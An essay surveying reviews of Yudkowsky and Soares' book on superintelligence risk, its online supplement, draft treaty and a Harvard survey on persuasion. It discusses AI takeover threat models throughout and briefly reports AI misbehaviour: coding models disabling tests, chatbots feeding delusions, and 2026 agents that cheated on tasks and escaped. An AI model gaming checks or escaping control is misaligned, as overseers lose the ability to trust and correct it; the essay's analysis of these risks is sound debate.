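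Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore argue that superintelligence is too dangerous to build without assuming fast takeoff. To argue that everyone will die, they need either fast takeoff or a strong reason to think the lessons won't carry over, and Collier is right that they left out a premise this conclusion needs. One respondent, apparently Harms, agrees that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain". He hopes the book will persuade people that the danger is extreme, but would be surprised if anyone became as confident as Yudkowsky just by reading it.

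Other reviewers noticed the same gap. According to *iabied paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, Yudkowsky and Soares have tried to broaden their old case, which assumed a fairly sudden takeoff, but still sound as though they believe it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the thesis rests on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The book discusses the last question least.

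### Evidence from current AI

Collier also calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She says Yudkowsky and Soares cite facts about current AI when these help their case and otherwise rely on pure reason. Chapter 2 argues that AIs will have strange values because companies grow them instead of crafting them. But Yudkowsky expected much the same outcome in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AIs by hand. She asks why the book spends so long on how current AIs work if hand-built and trained AIs would both end in disaster.

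The two cases could fail for different reasons. Programmers might not know how to write down the right values, while trainers might not be able to tell which values their training has produced. Harms quotes Yudkowsky as saying the book puts less weight on his old worry about an AI that shares nearly all our values but lacks one. Yudkowsky now expects an AI to get some things roughly right in training and then pursue them in a very different setting. Harms also thinks a discussion of current systems helps general readers, since these are the AIs they know. Yudkowsky and Soares could have explained in a page how their argument had changed, and the omission makes them look more stubborn than they are.

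Collier's complaint about Sydney is harder to answer. Sydney was the Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a New York Times journalist, and the book uses it as an example of AI growing into an alien shape. Collier says developers had since made such overtly hostile behavior vanishingly rare, which the book never mentions. She agrees that the same fixes may not work on much more capable systems, a premise the book's argument needs. The Sydney example would have been stronger if the book had acknowledged the fixes and explained why they wouldn't last.

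Harms replied that the problem was hardly solved, citing chatbots that feed delusions and coding models that quietly disable tests. The rogue agents at OpenAI in 2026 have made his position easier to defend, though they were mostly trying to cheat on their tasks, which is more like disabling tests than like Sydney's jealousy.

### The price of being blunt

Transformer's reviewer dislikes the book's sentences as much as its omissions, and quotes one that begins "but the researchers could not make it be true, that Sable would get". Every word is common, but the sentence isn't plain, because the grammar makes the reader wait to find out what the researchers couldn't do. Opinions on how readable the book is vary widely. The reviewer also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares describe their policies in the most shocking way possible, talking about bombing data centers when they could have said that the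 threat of force implicitly backs every international agreement.

Yudkowsky accepted that some people might be turned off, but thought that somebody "just has to say what's actually happening" (Albergotti, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, 2025).

The title, the bluntest sentence of all, leaves out the thesis's two conditions, about current techniques and present understanding. The omission matters because a researcher trying to invent better techniques can accept the full thesis, while the title implies that the work is hopeless.

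In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon (2025) argues that critics should judge the book's title by the claim the book defends. He thinks many of them disagree with a different claim. Critics who expect people to understand AI much better by the time anyone builds superintelligence aren't contradicting the book's thesis.

One commenter on this post called that a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a safer one when challenged. The bold claim is that everyone will die on the current path unless there is a miracle or a pause of perhaps 15 years or more, and the safer one is that everyone would die if a company simply scaled up today's methods without understanding them better. The commenter expects weaker AIs to do a huge amount of alignment research before superintelligence arrives, so today's methods may not be the ones that matter. Raemon admitted that his wording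 had been somewhat like this, and agreed that people could reasonably disagree about how different the techniques would need to be.

The commenter's example shows how broadly the condition can be read. They asked whether "current techniques" would still be a fair description after a million AIs, each somewhat smarter than a person, had each worked on the problem for 100 years. When someone questioned whether developers could get that much work out of AIs without slowing down, the commenter said that 100,000 AIs working for 20 years, a fiftieth as much labor, might remove most of the risk at a given level of ability. The commenter also said they might come to think the risk was higher than they had believed. Even two specialists who had thought about this for years couldn't easily settle what would count as a change of technique, so a general reader can't learn very much from the phrase in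 the book.

Someone at MIRI, apparently Harms, also rejects the narrow reading. The writer's reply calls it "dumb" to defend the book by saying that it covers only current alignment techniques, because what matters is whether future techniques will be good enough. The narrow reading makes the thesis easier to defend but much less useful as a warning, because the companies plan to develop new techniques.

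Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected more to the book's confidence than to the condition. In the comments on Raemon's post, he understood the authors to be claiming a risk of more than 98 percent, which he thought unreasonable for something so complex. He considered a claim of more than 20 percent highly defensible and enough to justify many of the same conclusions. He expected the stronger claim to put off many readers, but thought the book was probably still a net good.

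Soares softened the title when Yascha Mounk asked him in an interview what it meant, saying that if anyone builds superintelligence, everybody dying is "the most likely outcome". This adds the uncertainty Nanda wanted but still leaves out the condition about techniques. Adding "now" or "soon" to the title would have kept most of that condition. One commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* read the book's claim this way, as a warning against building superintelligence soon.

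## The online supplement and what was moved into it

Some of what reviewers found missing from the book is on its companion website, the detailed online reference that MIRI had been planning since 2024. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that the book stands on its own and covers "the entire core argument". They intend the supplement for people with a particular question or objection that the book had no room to address, and don't expect anyone to read it from beginning to end.

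### How it works

The page behind each chapter's QR code usually begins with questions that the supplement skips because the book already answers them. *Resources for Chapter 1*, for instance, leaves to the book the question of whether there is a practical limit to how smart something can get. *Resources for Chapter 2* does the same for gradient descent, and *Resources for Chapter 6* for how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone. The page then has questions answered online, some longer essays, and a link for submitting new questions. The Chapter 14 page has only links for readers who want to help.

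On the front page of the If Anyone Builds It website, MIRI credits the "herculean effort" of Mitch, Rob and the rest of its communications team. It also thanks its Technical Governance Team for help with a draft treaty. The answers use "we" for Yudkowsky and Soares, so readers will naturally take them as the authors' own, but the credits don't show who drafted which page.

The page for chapter 13 gives some idea of the supplement's size. If Anyone Builds It lists reading times for the page's 14 questions that add up to an hour, or 12,000 to 15,000 words at an ordinary reading speed. The page also leads to the draft treaty, which is roughly 20,000 words long, and two more essays. Together, this material is more than half the length of the book. If each of the other eleven or so pages had an hour of questions, the supplement would be about three times as long as the book. With half an hour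 each, it would be more than one and a half times as long.

Much of this material answers objections. The book mentions a long list of "hopes and copes" about how superintelligence might turn out well, and *Resources for Chapter 5* says the website goes through them. That page also discusses AI consciousness and morality. *Resources for Chapter 12* covers what AI labs do and claim, and whether people must accept some risk because nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe.

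Yudkowsky and Soares also moved much of the checking of their own comparisons online. *Resources for Chapter 10*, for example, discusses how informative that chapter's engineering comparisons are. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) credits them with acknowledging in the supplement that some comparisons make alignment look easier. Yudkowsky and Soares then give reasons why superintelligence could be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that this is one more analogy, and that one could equally point out that nuclear weapons descended from lethal explosives while AI has so far descended from fairly harmless chat assistants. That reply is weaker after the rogue agents of 2026 than it was in December 2025.

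The online supplement also contains the authors' admissions about gradient descent and the Sable story. Someone who reads only the printed book gets a more confident version of the argument than the authors are prepared to defend in detail.

### Monkeys and horses

Transformer's reviewer asked why a superintelligence would exterminate people when people keep monkeys around. A commenter under the *Book Review* replied that it is hard to address everything in 233 pages and linked to a part of the supplement that answers the question, "at least with respect to a different animal".

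In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the number of horses fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, after people invented cars. They say a similar decline would be the worst thing that has ever happened to humanity. They also consider horses lucky, because they remained useful for some farm work and for sport. If someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride, they argue, even fewer real horses would be left.

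Yudkowsky and Soares say a horse survived either because it was still useful or because somebody loved it. They again rule out the possibility that people would be useful to a superintelligence, so human survival depends on whether it cares about people. They say it is unlikely to care even a little if companies race to build it.

The figure of 80 percent makes the survival of horses much less comforting. The same loss among the world's 8.3 billion people would mean about 6.6 billion deaths. But it would also leave about 1.7 billion people alive, which falls short of the "everyone" in the title. To get from most people to everyone, the authors need the claim that the AI won't care. They assert it on this page and argue for it on others, including the one about whether AIs would care at least a little, so a reader who started with the review has to follow at least one more link to find the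 argument.

Changing the animal also causes a problem, because most wild monkeys are neither useful to people nor pets. Many survive because people haven't yet wanted their land, a third way to survive that the page about horses leaves out. The commenter's remark about endangered primates answers the reviewer better because it covers this case.

Whether people could survive in the same way depends on whether a superintelligence would leave any land or energy unused. *Resources for Chapter 5* lists "Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" among the questions that the printed chapter answers. Collier also found a reply in that chapter to the idea that an AI might not care enough to kill anyone. The commenter's link therefore leads readers back to the chapter that failed to satisfy the reviewer. The supplement gives good reasons not to take comfort from horses or monkeys, but it doesn't supply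 the missing proof that a superintelligence would necessarily exterminate us.

### Fast takeoff

The online supplement more directly addresses fast takeoff, which Collier complains the book barely mentions. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* begins with "Probably." Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear fission to explain how smooth progress can produce a sudden change. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each produces 0.99 new ones on average, there will probably be none left after 1,000 generations, but if each produces 1.01, there will be about 21 million. The underlying process is the same in both cases, and a little extra uranium is enough to move the reaction from the first to the second.

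They suspect that something similar happened with intelligence. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger, but only people have been to the moon. Nobody knows what made the difference, so nobody can tell how close an AI is to a similar threshold. The AI might only need to be a few times larger, or it might need a new architecture and ten years of research. AIs that build better AIs could also create a threshold.

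According to a note on the same page, language models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, based on an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size. That is like five or six successive jumps from the size of a chimpanzee's brain to the size of a human's. Companies can make such jumps quickly, but none of the several they had made by 2023 produced a break as sharp as the one between chimpanzees and people.

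The authors then say that the speed of takeoff doesn't affect their conclusion. Their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us. Thresholds matter because they leave less time to act. For example, hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to go the rest of the way.

This makes up for the missing defense of fast takeoff and deserved a page in the book. It doesn't answer Collier's main point, about learning from weaker AIs. The closest reply is elsewhere in the supplement, where the authors write that an AI people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth.

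After reading that reply, Kraus still couldn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a clean break. Kraus guesses that they assume a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and people. If so, thresholds matter to their conclusion, and they can't set thresholds aside as only a question of urgency.

### Chapter 13 and the draft treaty

One reader gave the book four stars but thought it was too long for the audience it needs to reach. The policy recommendations don't arrive until a few pages into the thirteenth chapter, after the whole Sable story. The reader found it ironic that the online material for that chapter, which seemed meant for completists, felt "more direct than the actual book itself".

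The layout probably contributes to this. Each question on the chapter 13 page comes with a one-line answer, so readers get the conclusion first and can decide whether they want the reasons. For example, the answer to "Is the situation hopeless?" is "No", followed by a minute of reading, while the answer to "Will there be warning shots?" is "Maybe", followed by 14 minutes. The parables, by contrast, make readers wait for the point. But short answers can sound too sure. The answer to whether some nations would reject a ban is "Not if they understand the threat", a bold prediction about how governments behave.

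*Resources for Chapter 13* also leads to the document written most directly for policymakers. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that many people, including members of the House and Senate, had asked them for specific proposals. MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty for a world whose leaders already understand the danger, so the draft isn't meant to convince doubters. The authors stress that they aren't policy experts and may have made "some foolish mistakes".

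The *Draft of a Treaty* defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors couldn't safely test for that, so most of the rules are about things they can count, such as chips and computations. Anyone who exceeds the limits on these without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

The limit on unmonitored hardware is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, twice the number the book describes as clearly safe. The drafters wanted a limit high enough that ordinary people would rarely break it by accident, and low enough to make a large training run impractically slow. A cluster at the limit would need about 76 years at full speed to do the 38 septillion computations that went into Llama 3.1 405B. If researchers learned to train an equally good model with a hundredth of the computation, the same cluster could do it in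 about nine months. That possibility is why the book also proposes a ban on research into more efficient methods, though the ban can look unnecessary there.

Each article of the draft treaty has a commentary on the drafters' choices and a section on precedents. The drafters modeled the new international agency on the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and reserved five of the fifteen seats on its council for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be able to sign, but the drafters point out that it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. These precedents are also analogies, but a congressional aide can check them against the treaties, unlike the parable of the alchemist.

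Transformer's reviewer had complained that the book doesn't explain why policymakers should take these measures, or why other proposals are inadequate. The commentary answers much of the first complaint but addresses the second in little more than a footnote. The footnote says that governments might prefer smaller steps that keep a shutdown possible, but that the authors advise against this because the situation is already out of hand.

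The drafters call their numerical limits guesses and say they left them in the text partly "to help it feel more concrete". The Sable story uses numbers for much the same purpose, but its narrator doesn't say which ones are guesses.

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised version of the supplement's treaty, now called an agreement, which runs to more than fifty pages. It gives less power to a central agency and leaves most of the verification to the main members, such as the United States and China. In an informal *Summary* (2026), MIRI makes a noticeably milder claim than the book's title, writing that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

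A version of the agreement also appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that better AI methods could weaken it and the political will doesn't yet exist.

### Whether the split works

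MIRI gives no visitor numbers on the supplement's front page or in its release-day post, so it is hard to know how many readers scan a code. Kraus quotes the website repeatedly, and 80,000 Hours lists it among the references for its video, together with several critiques of the book. But these are people who already work on AI or write about it, so their use of the website is little evidence of whether casual readers visit it.

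The case for the split is that no short book could answer every objection, and one that tried would lose the general readers it was written for. A skeptic who wants a reply can look one up, and MIRI can add to the website when someone sends in a good question. Kraus's review shows this working fairly well, since Kraus remained unpersuaded but could argue with the actual replies, including the sweeping claim that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

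The case against moving material into the supplement is that a printed argument ought to include its own premises. The supplement helps only readers who already have an objection in mind. Someone who never wonders whether lessons from weaker AIs will carry over has no reason to look for that page, and won't see the authors' concessions either. Skeptics are most likely to find both, although less skeptical readers probably need them more.

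It makes sense to put a 20,000-word treaty online, and most readers don't need the material on horses. But the premise about learning from weaker AIs belongs in the book, because the claim that everyone will die depends on it. Stating it and giving the best argument for it would have taken a page or two, which is shorter than the book's discussion of Chernobyl. Until that appears in print, the authors' claim that the book covers the entire core argument is hard to accept.

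Reading groups may help with this. On release day, MIRI published discussion questions for them and offered support, which could include free copies and help finding a discussion leader. It takes only one skeptical member for the whole group to hear the objection, and the leader can look up the reply beforehand.

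## What reviewers made of the writing and the argument

Reviewers usually judge the printed book alone, without the replies that a reading group's leader can give to a skeptical member. They disagreed about whether the book was clear and whether it was right, and those who praised it on one count often criticized it on the other.

This section covers sixteen reviews. Eight appeared in large newspapers and magazines, two in American trade publications, and two in the policy publications Lawfare and The Argument. Two are by LessWrong readers who call themselves semi-outsiders, and the other two came out in 2026. The reviews were chosen for variety, so the totals don't estimate how readers in general responded.

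### Clear and persuasive

David Shariatmadari, the Guardian's nonfiction books editor, called the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". He thought that anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments and that people could still avert disaster. Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times, found it readable and at times like a thriller. He thought its claims were credible and hoped they were wrong, because he could see no way to avoid the outcome it describes. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably want more readers to react as Shariatmadari did, since readers who share Whipple's despair have little reason to campaign.

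The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews praised the book's "accessible breakdown" of how companies build AI and found its warnings persuasive, although some scenarios seemed extreme or unrealistic. The reviewer thought it unrealistic, for example, to hope that world leaders could agree on what the problem is.

Mark Huntington, a physician in South Dakota, reviewed the book for the journal Family Medicine in 2026 and thought its tone was "not shrill". He repeats its comparison with DNA, in which scientists can read a genome without knowing why one person is a psychopath and another a saint. His ability to explain the argument to other doctors is better evidence that it is clear than a compliment would be. His agreement is weaker evidence that the argument is right, because he mentions only objections that the authors answer. Euan Lawson of the British Journal of General Practice almost blushed to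 write down the book's message because it seemed so melodramatic.

### Clear but wrong

In New Scientist, Jacob Aron called the book "extremely readable" but its argument "fatally flawed". He would rather people worked on "problems of science fact" such as climate change. Ian Leslie wrote in The Observer that the authors tell their story with "clarity, verve, and barely suppressed glee". He doubted that superintelligence is imminent, and that it would probably kill us all if it came. The first doubt doesn't affect the book's thesis, which gives no dates, but it is natural for readers who are being asked to act now.

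Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies' claims, reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement. He thought the authors presented their thesis thoughtfully and entertainingly, but that readers should take it with "an immense amount of salt". In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a short note on his review, he advises readers neither to panic nor to dismiss the book. In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, Lee Konstantinou quotes Marcus's worry that the authors are accidentally helping AI companies by hyping their products.

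Jeremy Williams of The Earthbound Report ruled out the book because of its title and left a free copy unread until he noticed that people he respected thought it was worth reading. He found it brisk and entertaining, and it explained aspects of machine learning he hadn't entirely grasped before. But its "cocksure confidence" frustrated him, especially because he thought that confidence disappeared when the authors had to say how anyone might stop AI research. He also feared that threatening people with annihilation makes it harder to have a sensible political conversation about slowing AI down.

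In Lawfare, Kraus praises the book's "persuasive prose" but judges its thesis unproven. He objects that in the Sable story, hundreds of companies adopt an astonishingly capable model without real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI rules, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. He expects job losses, scams and other disruptions to alert people much earlier. The rogue agents of 2026 support him on one point, since people found out within months that AIs were responsible. Kraus still shares the book's concern, because he thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

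### Two semi-outsiders

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by someone posting as dvd, who has a background in academic social science and national security. Before reading the book, dvd suspected that talk of extinction was partly a way for AI executives to make their products sound impressive. The book's effect on dvd was the opposite of the one Marcus feared. It weakened the suspicion, because its authors seemed sincere and were proposing something that would cost the companies money.

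The reviewer dvd called the book "genuinely pleasant to read" but said it put easy reading ahead of precision. Much of the reasoning is in analogies, and dvd had to guess how literally to take them. One example was sucralose, the sweetener that supposedly defeats evolution's purpose. If evolution was aiming at anything, dvd argued, it was reproduction, and in a rich society too much sugar causes obesity, which harms fertility. Sucralose then looks more like a patch that brings people closer to evolution's goal. The reviewer knew this wasn't the intended lesson, but wrote that "the trouble with analogies is that they don't tell me where to stop". Konstantinou had a similar doubt about the same example.

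In the review, dvd also complains that the book contains almost no facts about AI, and thinks it is at its best when it has some, as in the passage on glitch tokens. The authors mention their connections to important people in the industry but never tell a story about them, and dvd would have preferred the version Michael Lewis might have written. The book left dvd more worried but unconvinced. In the comments, dvd accepted at least a 10 percent chance that more than half of humanity would die or suffer severely, and would immediately press a pause button that had no side effects.

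*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* is by a reader who wanted a simple statement of Yudkowsky's case without reading over a million words of blog posts, and mostly got one. The reviewer thinks critics of the parables have forgotten who the book is for, since more technical versions of the case exist elsewhere. The reviewer ends "not persuaded, but grateful", and estimates the risk at around one in five.

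The Spanish reviewer hoped to find out what Yudkowsky thinks and would definitely recommend the book. The reviewer dvd hoped to learn about AI and couldn't think of anyone to recommend it to.

### Unclear and wrong

Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, found the book rambling, condescending and shallow. He accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares are earnest and not grifters, but says they are "just wrong" and rely on "flat assertions and shaky analogies" instead of scientific evidence.

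In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. He disliked its "weird, unhelpful parables" and the extra notes behind QR codes, and said that following its tangents was like being stuck in a room with annoying students who were trying mushrooms. His review is funny and probably did more than any other to make the book sound cranky, but he mainly criticizes the authors' manner and doesn't show which step of the argument fails.

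Byron was less hostile in The Washington Post. She found the projected results terrifying but "not all equally convincing", and wrote that the parables sometimes read like gibberish, "talking both down and up to the reader". A story about birds counting stones can do both, since it can feel written for children and may also seem obscure to a reader who can't yet see what it has to do with AI. She adds that Yudkowsky and Soares repeat themselves, put some of their theses in boldface, and still lose track of their argument at times. They also ignore other reasons to oppose AI, such as job loss, environmental damage and racism, although a book about extinction could hardly have covered them properly.

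The reviewer for Publishers Weekly thought some parables and analogies were "less effective than others" but didn't say which. Williams thought the comparison with alchemy was less successful than the one with space probes, but two people in Johnson's reading group liked the alchemist's story. The Publishers Weekly reviewer also found "precious few opposing viewpoints" in the book, yet considered it a frightening warning that people should reckon with.

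### Badly written but right to worry

Some reviewers who were already worried about AI were harsh about the prose. Transformer's reviewer wanted the book to be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. Collier, in Asterisk, thought it less coherent than the authors' earlier work.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* is the fullest example. Its reviewer knows and likes Yudkowsky, agrees with about half of what the authors say, and has argued with him about the rest for years. The reviewer thinks no company should be allowed to build superintelligence, but found the book "maddening". The reviewer thought the early chapters were poorly written and that many people won't reach the stronger second half, and described the parables as usually "exasperating" dialogues between someone who agrees with the authors and someone who doesn't.

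The Argument's reviewer also suggests a better analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people facing a superintelligence to a nineteenth-century army facing a modern one, or to animals facing humanity. The reviewer, a parent, compares people to a five-year-old trying to deceive an adult, who can work out what happened from the superglue on the floor and on the child's hands. This analogy involves only two minds, so it avoids the question, raised by comparing a superintelligence to all of humanity, of whether many AIs would cooperate with one another.

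Konstantinou, who teaches English at the University of Maryland, is a partial exception to the pattern. He isn't an AI specialist, and he found the Sable story both baroque and thin, but he thinks dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares would be a mistake. He most fears that alignment will succeed, and that powerful AIs will faithfully serve a few executives, investors and military leaders. He might well support a halt to AI development for that reason, which Yudkowsky and Soares barely discuss.

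### The sixteen reviews compared

| Reviewer | Publication | Found it clear? | Accepted the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shariatmadari | The Guardian | Yes | Mostly |
| Whipple | The Times | Yes | Yes |
| Kirkus | Kirkus Reviews | Yes | Mostly |
| Huntington | Family Medicine | Yes | Yes |
| Aron | New Scientist | Yes | No |
| Leslie | The Observer | Yes | No |
| Marcus | Times Literary Supplement | Yes | No, but worried |
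| Williams | The Earthbound Report | Yes | No |
| Kraus | Lawfare | Yes | No, but worried |
| Spanish reviewer | LessWrong | Yes | In part |
| dvd | LessWrong | Readable but imprecise | In part |
| Publishers Weekly | Publishers Weekly | In part | In part |
| Byron | The Washington Post | No | In part |
| The Argument | The Argument | No | About half |
| Becker | The Atlantic | No | No |
| Marche | The New York Times | No | Apparently not |

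Ten of the sixteen reviewers in the table found the book clear. Four of those ten accepted all or most of its argument, and none of the other six did. Clear writing may have helped persuade the four, but readers who already find a conclusion plausible are less likely to notice a missing step, so agreement may also have made the book seem clearer to them.

Reviewers with very different views of the danger doubted the proposed remedy. In Wired, Steven Levy thought the book's proposals even less likely than the extinction they are meant to prevent. dvd, whose best subject is international cooperation, compares ending such an alarming book with a call for a treaty to predicting a drug war on your street and then asking the homeowners' association for a stern resolution. dvd also faults the book for never mentioning the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under United Nations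 control, which failed under conditions dvd considers much more favorable.

### Specialists and newcomers

At least three of the sixteen reviewers had worked on AI or argued about its risks for years: Marcus, Kraus and the reviewer for The Argument. Two of those three found the book clear, as did eight of the other thirteen. These numbers don't suggest that specialists find the book more evasive than newcomers do, but they are far too small to settle the question. The security expert Bruce Schneier also called the book "sober but highly readable", though in an endorsement that the authors use to promote it.

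Newcomers can notice the same gaps as specialists. dvd couldn't see why an AI with unpredictable desires would reliably want to survive, or why there would be no period when it was strong enough to attack humanity but weak enough to lose. Collier and Kraus had similar trouble with the second point. On the first, dvd "felt like I was just missing something". The reviewer for The Argument, who knew that a missing step probably existed somewhere, looked for it in the online notes and was annoyed. One difference may be that newcomers blame themselves for a gap, while specialists blame the authors.

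Reviewers could also misread the book without finding it hard to follow. *Book of the Day* (McLauchlan, 2025), a lively and sympathetic review in the New Zealand Listener, reports that some of today's models think in vectors of 16,384 numbers. That is how the fictional AI Sable thinks, and McLauchlan seems to have mistaken it for a fact about current products. He also introduces alignment by saying that computer programs do exactly what programmers tell them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are more worried that nobody can tell an AI what to want. Both mistakes are easy to make when a book mixes real and invented technology and explains so much by comparison.

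McLauchlan raises an objection that most reviewers missed. If machine intelligences tend to consume everything they can reach, some alien civilization should have built one by now, and we might expect to see fewer stars. This is a fair question about how often this happens, but it offers little reassurance if such machines are rare or too far away to have reached us.

### Evasion and error

Aron, Leslie and Williams mainly think the authors made a case and got it wrong. Several other reviewers think the authors avoided making the case or hid something the reader needed, though they give quite different reasons from one another.

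The Argument's reviewer says the book hardly defends two premises that run through it. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The complaint is slightly unfair, because chapter 3 does argue that training an AI to succeed trains it to want things, but the book should have said more about why a much better chatbot couldn't be safe. In a footnote, the reviewer admits that the missing steps are usually in the online notes.

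Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a "linguistic sleight of hand" because they define intelligence as both predicting and steering the world. The reviewer objects that these are separate abilities, since Google Maps can predict a commute but can't drive the car. If intelligence includes steering by definition, the reviewer argues, any sufficiently intelligent machine will try to shape the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares have assumed what they needed to prove. The reviewer also finds the book's website more coherent than the book.

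Yudkowsky and Soares could drop their definition and restate the thesis about systems that both predict and steer, since a definition doesn't affect what a machine does. AI companies already sell such systems as agents. Reason's reviewer replies that engineers build the planning parts of an agent with traditional methods that people can read and understand. That reply was weak in 2025 and looks worse after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped while pursuing aims they had picked up in training. But the complaint still has merit, because a reader who accepts the definition in chapter 1 has already granted much of what The Argument's reviewer wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to defend.

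Konstantinou says the book "smuggles in" the idea that an AI would seek as much power as possible. Many different goals are easier to achieve with more power, which is a reason to expect an AI to seek some. But he writes that when he wants to cross the street, he has no urge to conquer the city, even if that would make crossing slightly easier. Similarly, dvd hates the mosquitoes in the backyard and could easily kill them, but doesn't spray because pesticide would also kill the butterflies and fireflies. A mind with several goals has to make tradeoffs, and dvd thinks this might leave room for people.

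Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the supplement that a single goal that can never be fully satisfied is enough to make an AI want all the remaining resources. As dvd points out, that doesn't address conflicts between goals. But the mosquitoes are a risky example, because they survive thanks to dvd's concern for butterflies that happen to live in the same yard. For people to survive in the same way, an AI would have to care about something that needs roughly the conditions people need, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it probably wouldn't.

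The Spanish reviewer makes a simpler charge, that the book uses experts selectively. Yudkowsky and Soares cite prominent researchers to show that the danger is widely recognized, but elsewhere portray the field as naive alchemists. They could reply that someone can be right about a danger and wrong about how to prevent it. One commenter with some experience in machine learning added that engineers' intuitions are mostly about training better models and have little to do with controlling a superintelligence. Both replies are reasonable, but including them in the book would have helped lay readers decide whom to trust.

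Other critics say the authors are hiding their beliefs. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses them of concealing a radical transhumanist agenda, meaning a wish to see humanity transformed or surpassed through technology. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (New Statesman), Watkins (2025) says the book tries to "sane-wash" Yudkowsky for people who buy books at airports. He says it "is not a serious book", though he thinks the three chapters about Sable are the best part.

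Yudkowsky and Soares do play down these hopes, but they don't hide them. Huntington quotes a passage from pages 91 and 92 in which they say that a carefully made mechanical mind could feel joy and marvel at the universe. Watkins also says they left out talk of nuclear strikes on data centers. Yudkowsky and Soares still propose conventional airstrikes, even at the risk of nuclear war, which would be odd in a book meant to make Yudkowsky look moderate.

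The most detailed charge of error comes from a newsletter review, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. The reviewer agrees with the first four chapters that nobody can fully predict or control a complicated thing that grew, whether it is an AI or a peacock, but thinks a superintelligence would face the same problem. Cells, battles and elections are also too complicated to predict, so the reviewer argues that an AI would have to run slow experiments like everyone else, and finds the book's suggestion that it might "crack the secrets of DNA" within a week far-fetched. The reviewer also considers chess a misleading comparison, because both players can see the whole board and start with equal forces, and points out that politicians stayed in charge during the Second World War even though Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing, who worked for them, were cleverer.

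The same reviewer suggests that people could defend themselves by asking other AIs for advice, just as a weak chess player can play evenly against a program by running a second copy of it. This is hard to reconcile with the part of the book the reviewer accepts, because if developers can't reliably make an AI follow instructions, people can't be sure that the AI advising them will help. The reviewer answers that prompting and further training already change how models behave and will probably continue to do so. That may be true, but it would also be a reason to doubt the first four chapters.

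## What studies show about persuading people of AI risk

Reviewers could say how the book affected them but could only guess how it would affect anyone else. The closest thing to a measurement comes from a talk about the book that Soares, one of its authors, gave at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. The audience answered the same questions before and after the talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

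### The Harvard survey

Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able to understand what people want than earlier kinds of AI.

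For the main question, people estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. They also said how confident they were in that answer, and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Of the about 180 people who attended, 129 completed the first survey, 113 the second and 89 both. Among those 89, the mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

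Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50 to 70 percent, much more than the mean. The mean gives a better idea of the change. The median is the middle person's answer, and the middle ranges are 20 points wide, so a few people moving from one range to the next can shift it by 20 points.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
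|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject. The drop among self-described experts comes from two people, so it is weak evidence that the event made experts less worried. None of the ten experts moved up, which is somewhat better evidence that the event didn't make them more worried.

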